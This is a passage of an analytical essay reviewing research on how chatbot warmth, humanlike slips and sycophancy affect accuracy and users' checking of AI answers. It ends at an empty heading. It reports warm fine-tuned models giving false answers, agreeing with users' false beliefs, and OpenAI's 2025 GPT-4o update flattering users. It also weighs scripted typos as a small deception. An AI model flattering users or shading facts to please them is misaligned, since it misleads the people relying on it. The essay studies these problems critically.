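Yazan and colleagues infer that warmth sways people when the chatbot is wrong, probably because they then face conflicting sources and feel unsure. But the coefficient for right answers was almost the same as for wrong ones, at 0.66. One estimate was statistically significant and the other narrowly missed, which doesn't show that they differ, and the researchers did not test whether they did. A simpler explanation, that people accepted more of whatever the warm chatbot told them, fits the data at least as well. That would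 raise overreliance but lower underreliance, and because half the answers were right, the two effects could largely cancel out. Across all six questions, people with the warm chatbot were if anything slightly more accurate (their odds of a correct answer were 1.2 times as high, p = .225).

People agreed more with the warm chatbot's wrong answers without becoming significantly less accurate. This can happen because each question had three wrong options, and picking the chatbot's wrong answer doesn't lower the accuracy of someone who would otherwise have picked a different wrong one. Still, the estimate points towards lower accuracy, and its interval includes a substantial loss.

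The evidence that warmth matters is weak. Yazan and colleagues included warmth in nine statistical models of agreement, accuracy and checking, several of which overlap, and it was significant in only one.

### Checking as a habit

The experiment found no significant effect of warmth on checking, but it had little chance of detecting one. The interval for the warm group's odds of visiting a source without AI runs from a tenth of the neutral group's odds to three times those odds. It is this wide because people differed greatly in how often they checked. 82 people visited at least one such source for every one of the six questions, 63 never visited one, and only 54 did so for some questions but not others. The difference between the groups therefore depended heavily on how many people who always checked happened to be in each.

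Such habits may also mean that a chatbot's manner has little effect on checking, at least during a twenty-minute survey. People were about as likely to visit a non-AI source when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. They were more likely to visit one if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, but they also rejected more of its correct answers on those questions.

Trust predicted checking much better than warmth did. People whose trust in chatbots was one standard deviation higher had about a fifteenth the odds of visiting a source without AI, and 2.7 times the odds of asking the same chatbot more questions. This fits the idea that trust leads people to check less. But people answered the trust questionnaire last, so the errors they found by checking may have lowered their trust.

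Checking also helped less than one might expect, since among people working without AI, those who visited more sources were no more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions on which sources disagree, and the elephants are an example. Bottlenose dolphins passed the mirror test in a 2001 study and Asian elephants in a 2006 one, but the elephant study became more famous, and several sources wrongly call it the first. If the quiz writer looked up the answer, she might well find sources that confirm her mistake.

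People who consulted other AI sources more often were more accurate. But they were no more accurate on the questions where they did so more than usual, so the advantage may have come from other differences between people rather than from the checking itself. People who knew more about how chatbots work did not check more, but they were better at finding the correct answer when the chatbot was wrong. In this experiment, then, a chatbot could have discouraged checking without causing many more errors.

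Most people who opened the survey abandoned it after the introduction, which Yazan and colleagues blame on the browser extension. Those who stayed knew that someone was recording their visits, and may have checked more than they normally would. Even so, 72% visited at least one other source during the six questions, which is close to the proportion of people who say they check. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, and about 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they did it at least some of the time.

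When Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven mentioned its warmth. Three said it had helped, while four held it against the chatbot, including one who found the chatbot "frequently incorrect despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor".

### The cheerful financial adviser

Yazan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment as evidence that people trust a sociable chatbot more even when its guidance is worse. In that experiment, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, 2025) had 31 people play investors with particular preferences and talk to two versions of a small language model. One had instructions to be extroverted and agreeable, and the other to be conscientious and reserved. Participants discussed four companies with each adviser and then ranked the companies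 as investments. The researchers compared these rankings with an expert's, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The average was 0.12 after talking to the extroverted adviser and 0.26 after talking to the conscientious one.

Takayanagi and colleagues' data do not firmly support either of their conclusions, that the extroverted adviser gave worse advice and that it won more trust. With only four companies to rank, the averages for two groups of 30 would typically differ by about 0.15 even if everyone ranked at random, which is slightly more than the gap the study found. Participants were almost equally content to rely on either adviser (5.15 and 5.04 out of 7, p = .600). The difference was significant only among people whose preferences both advisers had understood reasonably well (5.24 and 4.71, p = .034). Ratings of the advisers' knowledge did not differ in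 either analysis.

A clearer finding is that participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser as a decision aid (5.46 against 4.89, p = .005). But this adviser also described the companies more favourably, with more positive words and fewer negative or uncertain ones, and it tended to pass over serious drawbacks. Participants may have preferred it because of these favourable descriptions rather than its personality.

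Another part of the study suggests that manner might matter so much because people who can't tell good advice from bad have little else to judge an adviser by. A further 29 people compared an adviser that knew their preferences with one that did not. Their rankings matched the expert's better after they talked to the first (0.31 against 0.11), but they trusted the two about equally. When the adviser that was supposed to know their preferences had misunderstood them, their rankings tended to run opposite to the expert's (−0.23).

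Other evidence on warmth and liking is mixed. In a 2024 experiment by Xiao and colleagues, cited by Yazan and colleagues, warmth made chatbots seem less risky but did not make people more willing to accept them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. Those with more favourable attitudes to AI were less likely to correct its wrong suggestions. This suggests that liking an AI system leads people to accept its errors, but the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, and approving of AI in general is different from being fond of one chatbot. People also corrected fewer errors when it took extra effort, so some may leave an error uncorrected simply to avoid the work of fixing it.

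### When an error seems normal

A chatbot's manner may also affect what people do after they notice an error. Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026) propose in *Artificial Normality* that this happens in four steps. A chatbot with humanlike features seems human to its users. Users expect people to make mistakes, so a minor error by such a chatbot seems normal. People look for the cause of things that seem abnormal, so they are less likely to ask why this error happened. Because they haven't traced it to a fault in the chatbot, they remain satisfied. Two experiments generally supported the theory.

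Suppose the chatbot tells the quiz writer that a bridge opened in 1932 and, two messages later, that it opened in 1923. If she thinks of it as a machine, she may wonder what went wrong and recheck its earlier answers, including the one about elephants. If it seems more like a slightly muddled colleague, she may just look up the date and carry on. She gets the date right either way, but in the second case she has ignored a sign that the chatbot's other answers may be wrong too.

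A corrected typo could do harm even if it doesn't make anyone fonder of the chatbot. Bluvstein and colleagues found that such typos make a chat agent seem more human, and people may then be less alarmed by its next visible error. No experiment seems to have tested the two steps together.

The theory is also about satisfaction, and a satisfied customer may still have spotted and rejected every wrong answer. In an earlier study, *Is It Me, or Is It You?*, some of the same researchers (Hildebrandt, Brendel and Dennis, 2024) proposed that a chatbot that seems human might satisfy people despite its errors, either by changing how they explain the errors or by meeting their desire for company. In two online experiments with 252 participants, they report an effect only through the desire for company. This casts doubt on the step that matters most for checking, the change in how people explain errors.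 Someone who enjoys a chatbot's company has no particular reason to stop investigating its mistakes.

Brendel and colleagues advise companies that a humanlike design matters most for error-prone chatbots, such as those based on language models. That advice makes sense for keeping customers satisfied, but it is backwards for customers who need correct answers, because error-prone chatbots are the ones whose errors most need investigating.

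People do not always forgive a machine's errors more readily because it seems human. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues in which people were more forgiving of errors by a more humanlike chatbot. But *Humanizing Machines* (2025) cites work by Jiang and colleagues for the opposite claim, that people severely punish systems that converse like humans for errors or shallow reasoning. The severity of the error might explain the disagreement, since the theory of Brendel and colleagues covers only minor errors. People did not forgive the expressive robot Pepper for interrupting and arguing illogically, despite its lifelike manner.

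### Errors too rare to look for

People may also check a machine less because it is usually right. Automation researchers call this complacency when people check too little. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most definitions require that a person monitors an automated system, does so less than they should, and performs worse as a result.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, were the first to show this in an experiment. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, some of which it missed. The share it caught was constant for some people, either high or low, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant automation were substantially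 worse at noticing what it had missed than those with alternating automation. When monitoring the system was their only task, people noticed the failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automation was.

Complacency in that experiment therefore depended on people having other work to do and on the automation performing consistently. Later studies found that complacency is also more likely when automation is highly reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a study in which people caught more failures when the automation failed more often, though still fewer than when they did the job by hand. The quiz writer also has other work to do, since she is trying to finish a quiz.

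Checking less as errors become rarer is often sensible, though. Suppose looking up an answer takes her one minute and catches half of all wrong answers, and a wrong answer in the quiz would lead to 20 minutes of argument. Checking then saves 10 minutes on average if the answer is wrong and nothing if it is right, so it is worthwhile only if more than one answer in ten is wrong. If the chatbot errs 2% of the time, she should skip the check. Charm would do harm here if it made her think the error rate was 2% when it was 20%.

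When a chatbot makes fewer errors, overreliance (the share of its errors that people accept) can rise even as the number they accept falls. If a chatbot gets 10 of 100 answers wrong and its user catches half of the errors, the user accepts five wrong answers. If a better chatbot gets two of 100 wrong and the user catches only a tenth of the errors, overreliance rises from 50% to 90%, but the user accepts an average of 1.8 wrong answers.

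Not everyone becomes complacent. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people often underestimate automation that is good but imperfect, possibly because they expect it to be flawless, as with the forecasting models mentioned earlier. Few people seem to expect that of chatbots. In a May 2025 survey by Kelley and colleagues, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and a majority thought it makes typos at least sometimes, so a typo from a chatbot would not surprise most of them.

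Coming across AI errors may teach people to check. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) describes a survey of 380 students, of whom 42% had repeatedly come across court cases that an AI system had made up. These students rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, while those who had never come across a made-up case rated theirs at 2.8. But people who check more citations also find more fakes, so the checking may have come first.

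Simple errors by the best models are now uncommon. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test used only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the results overstate everyday error rates. The five best models still answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

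The errors that remain are hard to predict. The test consists of 136 groups of four closely related questions, and the researchers put every question to each model six times. From the results, they calculated that the same five models would, on average, answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each 86% of the time. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a group, it usually failed on only one of the four questions. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which produced 78 failures, compared with 11 for the other three questions combined. Trying a chatbot on a similar question is therefore a poor way to check its answer to the original one.

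People's sense of what is difficult is also a poor guide to which answers need checking. Across 19 types of question, those that people found harder tended to be easier for the models (a correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. People found counting objects and reading text in pictures easy, but these were among the models' weakest areas.

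Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions from a public collection that language models had answered badly, but newer models could answer most of them, so the researchers wrote five of their six questions themselves. As a result, participants saw wrong answers far more often than most users would. They visited other sources no more often for later questions than for earlier ones, though seeing so many errors should have made them more watchful. Warmth might have a different effect on people who have seen a chatbot get fifty answers right in a row.

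### How to test a harmless slip

No experiment seems to have shown people a chatbot making a harmless slip and then measured how they handled its later errors. A test could have three groups talk to the same chatbot, knowing it was a chatbot. Early in the conversation, one group would see no slip and another would see a corrected typo. The third would see an unnecessary correction, such as one synonym replaced with another, because any correction might make people read more closely. The chatbot would then give all three groups the same 20 answers to factual questions, four of them wrong but plausible. A fourth group would answer the questions without the chatbot, to show how often people make the same mistakes unaided.

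A study of this question would need to record separately whether people doubted an answer, checked it and accepted it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier studies similarly, by whether they focused on scepticism, verification or reliance. The distinction matters because people don't always act on their doubts. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. But they revised their own ratings nearly as often after a correct assessment (17%) as after a planted error (21%), so their detection rate alone would be a poor guide to whether they changed their ratings.

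Participants could all consult the same set of web pages, as Yazan and colleagues suggest for future laboratory work, so that their checks would be comparable. Some pages would give the right answer and others would repeat the chatbot's mistake, so that the researchers could distinguish people who didn't check from those who checked without finding the mistake. Half of the participants would rate how much they liked and trusted the chatbot just after the slip, before they could discover any errors. The other half would rate it only at the end, in case answering the questions earlier made people more wary.

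The explanations for how a slip might work predict different results:

| Effect of the slip | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| It charms people into trusting the chatbot | More | More | Fewer |
| It reminds them to look for errors | Fewer | About the same | More |
| It makes the chatbot seem careless | Fewer | Fewer | More |

Another version could vary the slip and the chatbot's friendliness independently, to test whether a typo has any added effect when the chatbot is already friendly. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) uses this kind of design. Each of its eight chatbots combines a human photograph or a picture of a computer, the name "David" or "bot#156", and a humanlike or machinelike way of communicating.

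The experiment would have to be large, because a single typo probably has less effect than emojis and compliments in every answer. Suppose the typo raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50% to 55%. If each person saw one wrong answer, the researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each person saw four, they would need roughly 850 per group, assuming that people differed from one another as much as they did in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. That experiment had about 100 people per chatbot. Testing whether the typo affected acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones would take even more people.

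## Does training a model to be warm make it less accurate?

Yazan and colleagues made a chatbot warmer by rewriting its answers while keeping the facts the same. But a company that wants a warm chatbot has to change how the model itself writes, and that may also change the facts it gives. A friendly chatbot could then give the quiz writer more wrong answers and also make her more willing to accept them.

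### How a chatbot gets its personality

A language model first learns to predict text from a large amount of writing, which gives it no particular manner. Developers then train it further, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages of this training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model answers many prompts, the company scores the answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, but also whether users like it.

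Companies can also adjust a model's manner without training it by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. In January 2026, OpenAI used a new system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*.

Developers publish descriptions of the personality they want their models to have. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* sums up the default style in its Model Spec as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". In a later version of the spec, OpenAI (2025) asks for a little more distance, so that the model sounds "like a colleague, rather than a close personal friend". In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks for a model that is helpful, honest and "caring about the world". Anthropic also tries to give its models traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness, according to *SpecEval* (2025).

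The companies have commercial as well as kindly reasons to make their models warm. OpenAI's first statement on a failed update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, acknowledges that ChatGPT's default personality "deeply affects the way you experience and trust it". Anthropic writes that commercial success allows it to do research on the most advanced models, and a pleasant assistant presumably sells better. Users also complained that some OpenAI models were too sycophantic and others too cold, and OpenAI then let people adjust ChatGPT's warmth, enthusiasm and use of emojis (Çıtak, 2025, *OpenAI gives users a mixing board for AI personality*).

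None of these documents asks a model to please people with falsehoods. OpenAI instructs its models not to tell white lies or change a factual answer to suit the user's opinion. *Listing the virtues from Claude's "Constitution"* quotes Anthropic's rule that Claude "should not even tell white lies". In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Anthropic's Amanda Askell describes telling people something hard to hear as a way of caring for them. But even when a company asks for both warmth and honesty, training for one can weaken the other.

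### Warmer models, more errors

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher ran the main experiment on this question and published it in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 of ChatGPT's replies in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve the meaning and the facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations, a procedure they call warmth fine-tuning. The models were GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and two sizes of Llama, with 8 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

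To check that the training had worked, the researchers used a program that estimates whether text is more likely to follow words like "My friend said" or "The stranger said". People who rated the answers also found the trained models warmer. The original and warm versions of each model then answered the same questions in their own words. The disinformation set had 125 questions, and each of the others had 500.

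| Question set | What it tests | Average rise in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Resistance to conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the questions. After adjustment for differences between models and question sets, warmth fine-tuning raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points and multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by about 1.5. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives an example in which models were asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. An original model replied that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm version invited the user to explore "this intriguing piece of history together" and said that declassified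 American documents supported the idea.

The researchers also added to each question a sentence about the user's feelings, their relationship with the chatbot or how much was at stake. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

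In another version, the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals' in this version. This is evidence of greater sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated belief even when it is false. But only about four of the 11 points reflect extra agreement, because the warm models' error rate was already 6.8 points higher when the user stated no belief and expressed no emotion. When the user stated a false belief and also expressed an emotion, the gap was 12.1 points.

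Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn this trade-off from human writing. People who want to seem kind may soften a hard truth or tell a white lie, especially to a struggling friend, so warm language often appears alongside evasion. That would explain why accuracy fell further when users expressed sadness. It explains the TriviaQA result less well, because trivia questions contain no hard truths to soften.

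The article's abstract puts the rise in errors at 10 to 30 points, and the university's press release repeats the range for tasks such as giving medical advice. But none of the four averages in the table reaches 10 points, and the average for medical questions is 8.6. Averages exceed 10 only when the user is sad or states a false belief. Higher figures must come from particular models under particular conditions. In a chart of results for three of the models, the scale is marked down to a loss of 25 points for Qwen-32b, but only 10 for Llama-70b and 6 for GPT-4o. The article does not explain how the researchers arrived at their range, but it seems to describe the worse cases. For a plain question, 7.4 points is the better summary.

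### Was warmth to blame?

Further training can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with its tone, so the researchers ran four checks.

They first gave the models standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The warm versions did about as well as the originals, except that the smaller Llama lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. These results rule out a general loss of ability or of safeguards in the four larger models. A developer who ran only the standard tests would therefore have missed the problem. However, the general-knowledge test was multiple-choice, while the four main question sets called for free text, so warmth may do most of its harm when a model answers in its own words.

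Warm answers were also shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter answers tended to contain more errors. Adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth only from 7.43 to 6.99 points, so length explains little of it. But the adjustment could not account for how much of each answer was pleasantries, which may leave less room for facts in an answer of the same length.

In the most informative check, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. If the conversations or the training procedure had made the warm models less accurate, the cold models should have become less accurate too. Instead, their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Fine-tuning alone is therefore unlikely to explain the accuracy losses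 in the warm versions of these three models.

The comparison has two weaknesses, though. Learning to be direct may make a model more accurate, which could hide some damage caused by the training. The cold GPT-4o also had gentler training, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) less than half the warm model's, because cold training was unstable at higher rates.

Finally, instead of fine-tuning the same three models, the researchers used a system prompt to tell them to be warm. Errors tended to rise again, though less than after fine-tuning and less consistently. The largest drops in accuracy were 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, both when users stated false beliefs. These models had received no extra training, so side effects of training can't fully explain the rise in errors.

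The checks do not separate the effect of friendliness from that of agreement. The warm rewrites used informal language and expressed empathy, but they also assured users that what they thought or felt made sense. A model trained to validate users in this way may become more likely to agree with them when they are wrong. The result therefore applies to one way of training warmth, and training without the validating language might reduce accuracy less. The rewriting may also have softened some corrections despite the instructions, and the researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals.

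All five models date from 2024, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that large developers may use more sophisticated training, but expect many makers of companion and counselling apps to use simple fine-tuning like the study's. No one seems to have repeated the experiment on the best models of 2026.

### A dispute about the cause

In an October 2026 reply, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues argued that the earlier experiment lacked a crucial comparison to a model trained on the same conversations in their original tone. They prepared three versions of 15,870 conversations from the same source. One kept the original replies, one made them all warm, and one adapted the tone to the subject. They trained three small models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on each version.

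They built a second collection of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, in a warm and an adaptive version. The table gives their average results for the three models on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA.

| Training data | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Conversations, original tone | −6.3 |
| Conversations, warm tone | −5.9 |
| Conversations, adapted tone | −5.8 |
| Examples like the test questions, warm tone | −0.6 |
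| Examples like the test questions, adapted tone | −1.9 |

Training on the conversations reduced accuracy as much with their original tone as with a warm one. Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause is distribution shift, a mismatch between the text a model trains on and the tasks it faces. Rambling conversations prepare a model poorly for exam questions, and the loss of accuracy almost disappeared when the training examples resembled the test.

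This seems to contradict the cold fine-tuning result, but both teams may be right about the models they tested. Shi and colleagues used only small models, and the small Llama was also the only model that lost general knowledge in the Oxford experiment, which did not include a cold version of it. Shi's team also trained on about ten times as many conversations, which gave the models more opportunity to lose knowledge. And they used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth did little harm in that format. Small models may lose accuracy after any training of this kind, and larger ones mainly after training for warmth.

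Some of the reply's own results suggest that warmth does matter. With the Oxford team's warmth instructions as a system prompt, GPT-4o-mini's TriviaQA score fell from 73% to 62%. The model received no training, so distribution shift can't explain the drop. The scoring may explain part of it, because the test looked for an exact match and a chatty answer could fail on its wording. The model got its best TriviaQA score when it was told to be warm about feelings but direct about facts. But the effects varied between models. The same warmth instructions raised the small Llama's mathematics score from 39% to 65% and halved its score on medical reasoning.

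The task-matched training succeeded, but it could have masked some harm from warmth. Its examples came from the training portions of ten datasets chosen to match the skills that the tests measured, so the models had in effect practised for the tests, and there was no version with an unchanged tone for comparison. The warm version also did badly on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. Scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points in the three models. With the adapted tone, two scores fell by less and the third rose by 20 points. A uniformly warm model may therefore still be able to produce the right answer but be less likely to give it when someone is pressing for another.

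Adapting the tone did little to reduce sycophancy. In the small Llama, where it helped most, the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion rose only from 3.7% to 9.6%.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether emotional messages made models less accurate, by adding sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to factual questions. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 4 points in both original models, and by 5 and 1 points in their warm versions. These small models therefore show no sign of the Oxford finding that warm models lose more accuracy when users are emotional, although the averages combine sadness with other emotions.

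They also question the program that Ibrahim and colleagues used to measure warmth. Its choice of the more empathetic of two answers matched people's only 31% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4o. But empathy is not quite the same as warmth, and the Oxford team's human raters had confirmed that the trained models seemed warmer.

Evidence from a somewhat newer model suggests that the amount of warmth matters. In *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash edited replies to medical questions to make them "Empathic", "High Empathic" or "Extreme Empathic". The mildest instruction preserved more than 90% of the factual content. With the stronger instructions, the replies still contained the original facts, but nearly twice as much text surrounded them, and the share of statements that matched the original fell by 13 percentage points. Nobody had approved the added statements,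 though they may be true.

Two attempts to train character traits with reinforcement learning had different results. When Shi and colleagues rewarded a small model for empathy, it became more empathetic but worse at recalling facts and less honest. They did this only once, with one model. OpenAI's researchers rewarded traits they considered beneficial, and performance improved on 44 of 53 evaluations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models broadly safer and harder to manipulate*. So training a model's character doesn't have to make it worse, but a trait that makes a model harder to manipulate is very different from friendliness.

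OpenAI maintains that it can make a model warmer without this drawback. In Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025), a spokesperson said that warmth and sycophancy "come from different behaviors in the model" and that the company can train and test them independently. The statement included no test results, but it is compatible with the Oxford findings. Ibrahim and colleagues claim only that warmth and accuracy may not be independent by default, and that combining them takes deliberate effort. The evidence supports that claim. Simple ways of making a model warm often make it less accurate or less candid, but the size of the loss depends on the model and the method, and careful training may avoid much of it.

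### The update that pleased too much

OpenAI had already made a model too agreeable without meaning to. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, partly to improve ChatGPT's default personality. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

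OpenAI later said the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores used in reinforcement learning. OpenAI thought the changes had together weakened the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made things worse because users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but its release process included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and released the model. It now calls this the wrong decision and says it is adding tests for sycophancy.

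A thumbs-up roughly measures how much a user likes an answer. The quiz writer might well give one to the answer about elephants, because she thinks it is right. Users can mark an answer down for an error only if they notice it, so they may rate a convincing wrong answer as highly as a correct one. They may rate it even higher if it is the answer they were hoping for.

The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Fortune, guessed that users prefer flattery when they compare two answers side by side but hate getting it in every answer. OpenAI gave a similar explanation in its first statement, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

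OpenAI's update shows that a company can train a model to please people at the expense of candour, and that its usual tests may not reveal this. Training on user ratings is only one way to produce this effect, since the Oxford experiment used no ratings. The update does not show that a warm tone causes factual errors, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures on the update's accuracy.

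### Training a model to slip

The errors that warm models make are different from endearing mistakes. The warm models gave wrong answers about medicine and history, whereas the corrected typos that Bluvstein and colleagues tested were harmless. A model could make either kind of error without the other.

No developer seems to train a model to make harmless slips on purpose. OpenAI's Model Spec sets "correct spelling, grammar, and punctuation" as a default, though a business that builds a chatbot on one of OpenAI's models could presumably instruct it to misspell a word now and then. OpenAI also tells its models not to pretend to be human, which a staged typo arguably does. The closest thing in OpenAI's release notes is a June 2025 update that gave ChatGPT's voice a more realistic rhythm, including pauses, which make a machine sound more human but aren't mistakes.

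A company might still train a model to make mistakes and not disclose it. The researchers' summary of their study for the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) describes the training of models' characters as largely undocumented.

### More errors, and more of them accepted

Warmth could mislead people by making a model less accurate and its users less critical, and the two effects would multiply. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and its user accepts half of the wrong ones. Training the chatbot to be warm raises its wrong answers to 27.4, in line with the average increase Ibrahim and colleagues found. Its warmth also doubles the odds that the user accepts a wrong answer, as in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, so she accepts 67% of them rather than half.

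| | Wrong answers (of 100) | Share accepted | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| User is less critical | 20 | 67% | 13.4 |
| Chatbot is less accurate | 27.4 | 50% | 13.7 |
| Both | 27.4 | 67% | 18.4 |

Accepted errors rise from 10 to about 18, and the two effects contribute about equally. A study of only the model or only its users would miss more than half of the increase.

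The calculation is only an illustration. The two increases come from different studies, which made their chatbots warm in different ways, and both starting points are assumptions. No one has measured both effects with the same model and the same users. The evidence that warmth makes people accept more errors is also weak, and a warm model's extra errors might be easier to spot than the ones Yazan and colleagues chose.

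A more accurate chatbot would do less harm. If it got 3 of 100 answers wrong and warmth training raised the odds of an error by half, as it did on average in the Oxford experiment, it would get about 4.5 wrong. With the same change in the user's behaviour, accepted errors would double, but only from 1.5 to 3 per 100 answers.

The calculation also treats every accepted error as one the chatbot introduced, but sycophancy often leaves people with errors they already had. Suppose the quiz writer had told the chatbot she thought the answer was Asian elephants, and it had agreed. Its agreement would not have changed her mind, but a more candid chatbot might have told her about the dolphins.

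## How can a machine be likeable without being trusted too much?

A company that wants people to like its chatbot could program it to mistype a word now and then and correct itself. Bluvstein and colleagues mention that some programmers competing for the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for programs that imitate people in conversation, added typos to make their programs seem more human. The aim of that contest was to fool the judges. It is less clear whether a scripted typo deceives someone who knows she is talking to a machine.

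### Is a staged typo deceptive?

People can enjoy a puppet's stumble while knowing it is staged, and a chatbot's slips and hesitations might make a conversation more comfortable in the same way. Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, criticise humanlike chatbots but accept that emotionally fluent replies may help people who are lonely, anxious or find communication difficult. Bluvstein and colleagues found that corrected typos made an agent seem more human even to people who knew it was a chatbot, so they argue that a company can disclose that its agent is a chatbot and still benefit. They say they did not mean to give companies a tool for manipulating customers, and warn that their finding might tempt some to pass off a bot as a person.

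Knowing that a chatbot is a machine prevents some of the false beliefs a typo could cause, but not all of them. Typing "helo" for "help" suggests that a finger hit the wrong key, which few people will believe if they know they are talking to a program. The correction suggests that the chatbot reread its message and noticed the mistake, which is easier to believe of a program. If the quiz writer concludes that the chatbot checks what it writes, the company has misled her about what she needs to know, and a notice that she is talking to an AI does not correct that belief.

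Bhat and Long call effects of this kind "affective misinformation". They worry that a warm tone, a remembered detail or a pause can lead people to believe a chatbot cares or thinks when it doesn't, even if everything it tells them is true. One of their examples is text that appears gradually, as if the chatbot were thinking. They suggest letting users turn this off, or telling them that responses are "generated instantly but shown slowly to feel more conversational". The example is weak because language models produce text piece by piece, and many chatbots display it as it arrives. The suggested notice would be false for those chatbots. But their objection does apply to a scripted typo, which has no technical cause.

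Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2025) argue in *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models* that people assign chatbots social roles that the technology doesn't justify, which can lead to unwarranted trust. One remedy they propose is "frictional design", which deliberately makes some interactions less smooth.

A company could test whether its typos deceive people by telling users that they are deliberate, perhaps in a settings menu with a switch to turn them off. If people still found the typos charming, they would be a harmless performance. If the charm vanished, it must have depended on people believing the typos were accidental. No one seems to have tried this. Without such a notice, a scripted correction of a typo is probably a small deception. It matters little in a chat about hobbies, but more when someone is deciding whether to check the machine's answer.

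Scripted mistakes also make real mistakes less informative. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people diagram tasks and an AI system that made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. The more errors people saw, the less they used the system, which is a sensible response to real errors.

In the earlier example of careful and careless chatbots, a typo raised the error rate a user should expect from 12.5% to about 16%. Suppose careful chatbots mistype in 2% of conversations and careless ones in 6%. If designers add scripted typos to another 20% of conversations with both kinds, a typo should raise the expected error rate to only about 13%.

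### Admitting uncertainty

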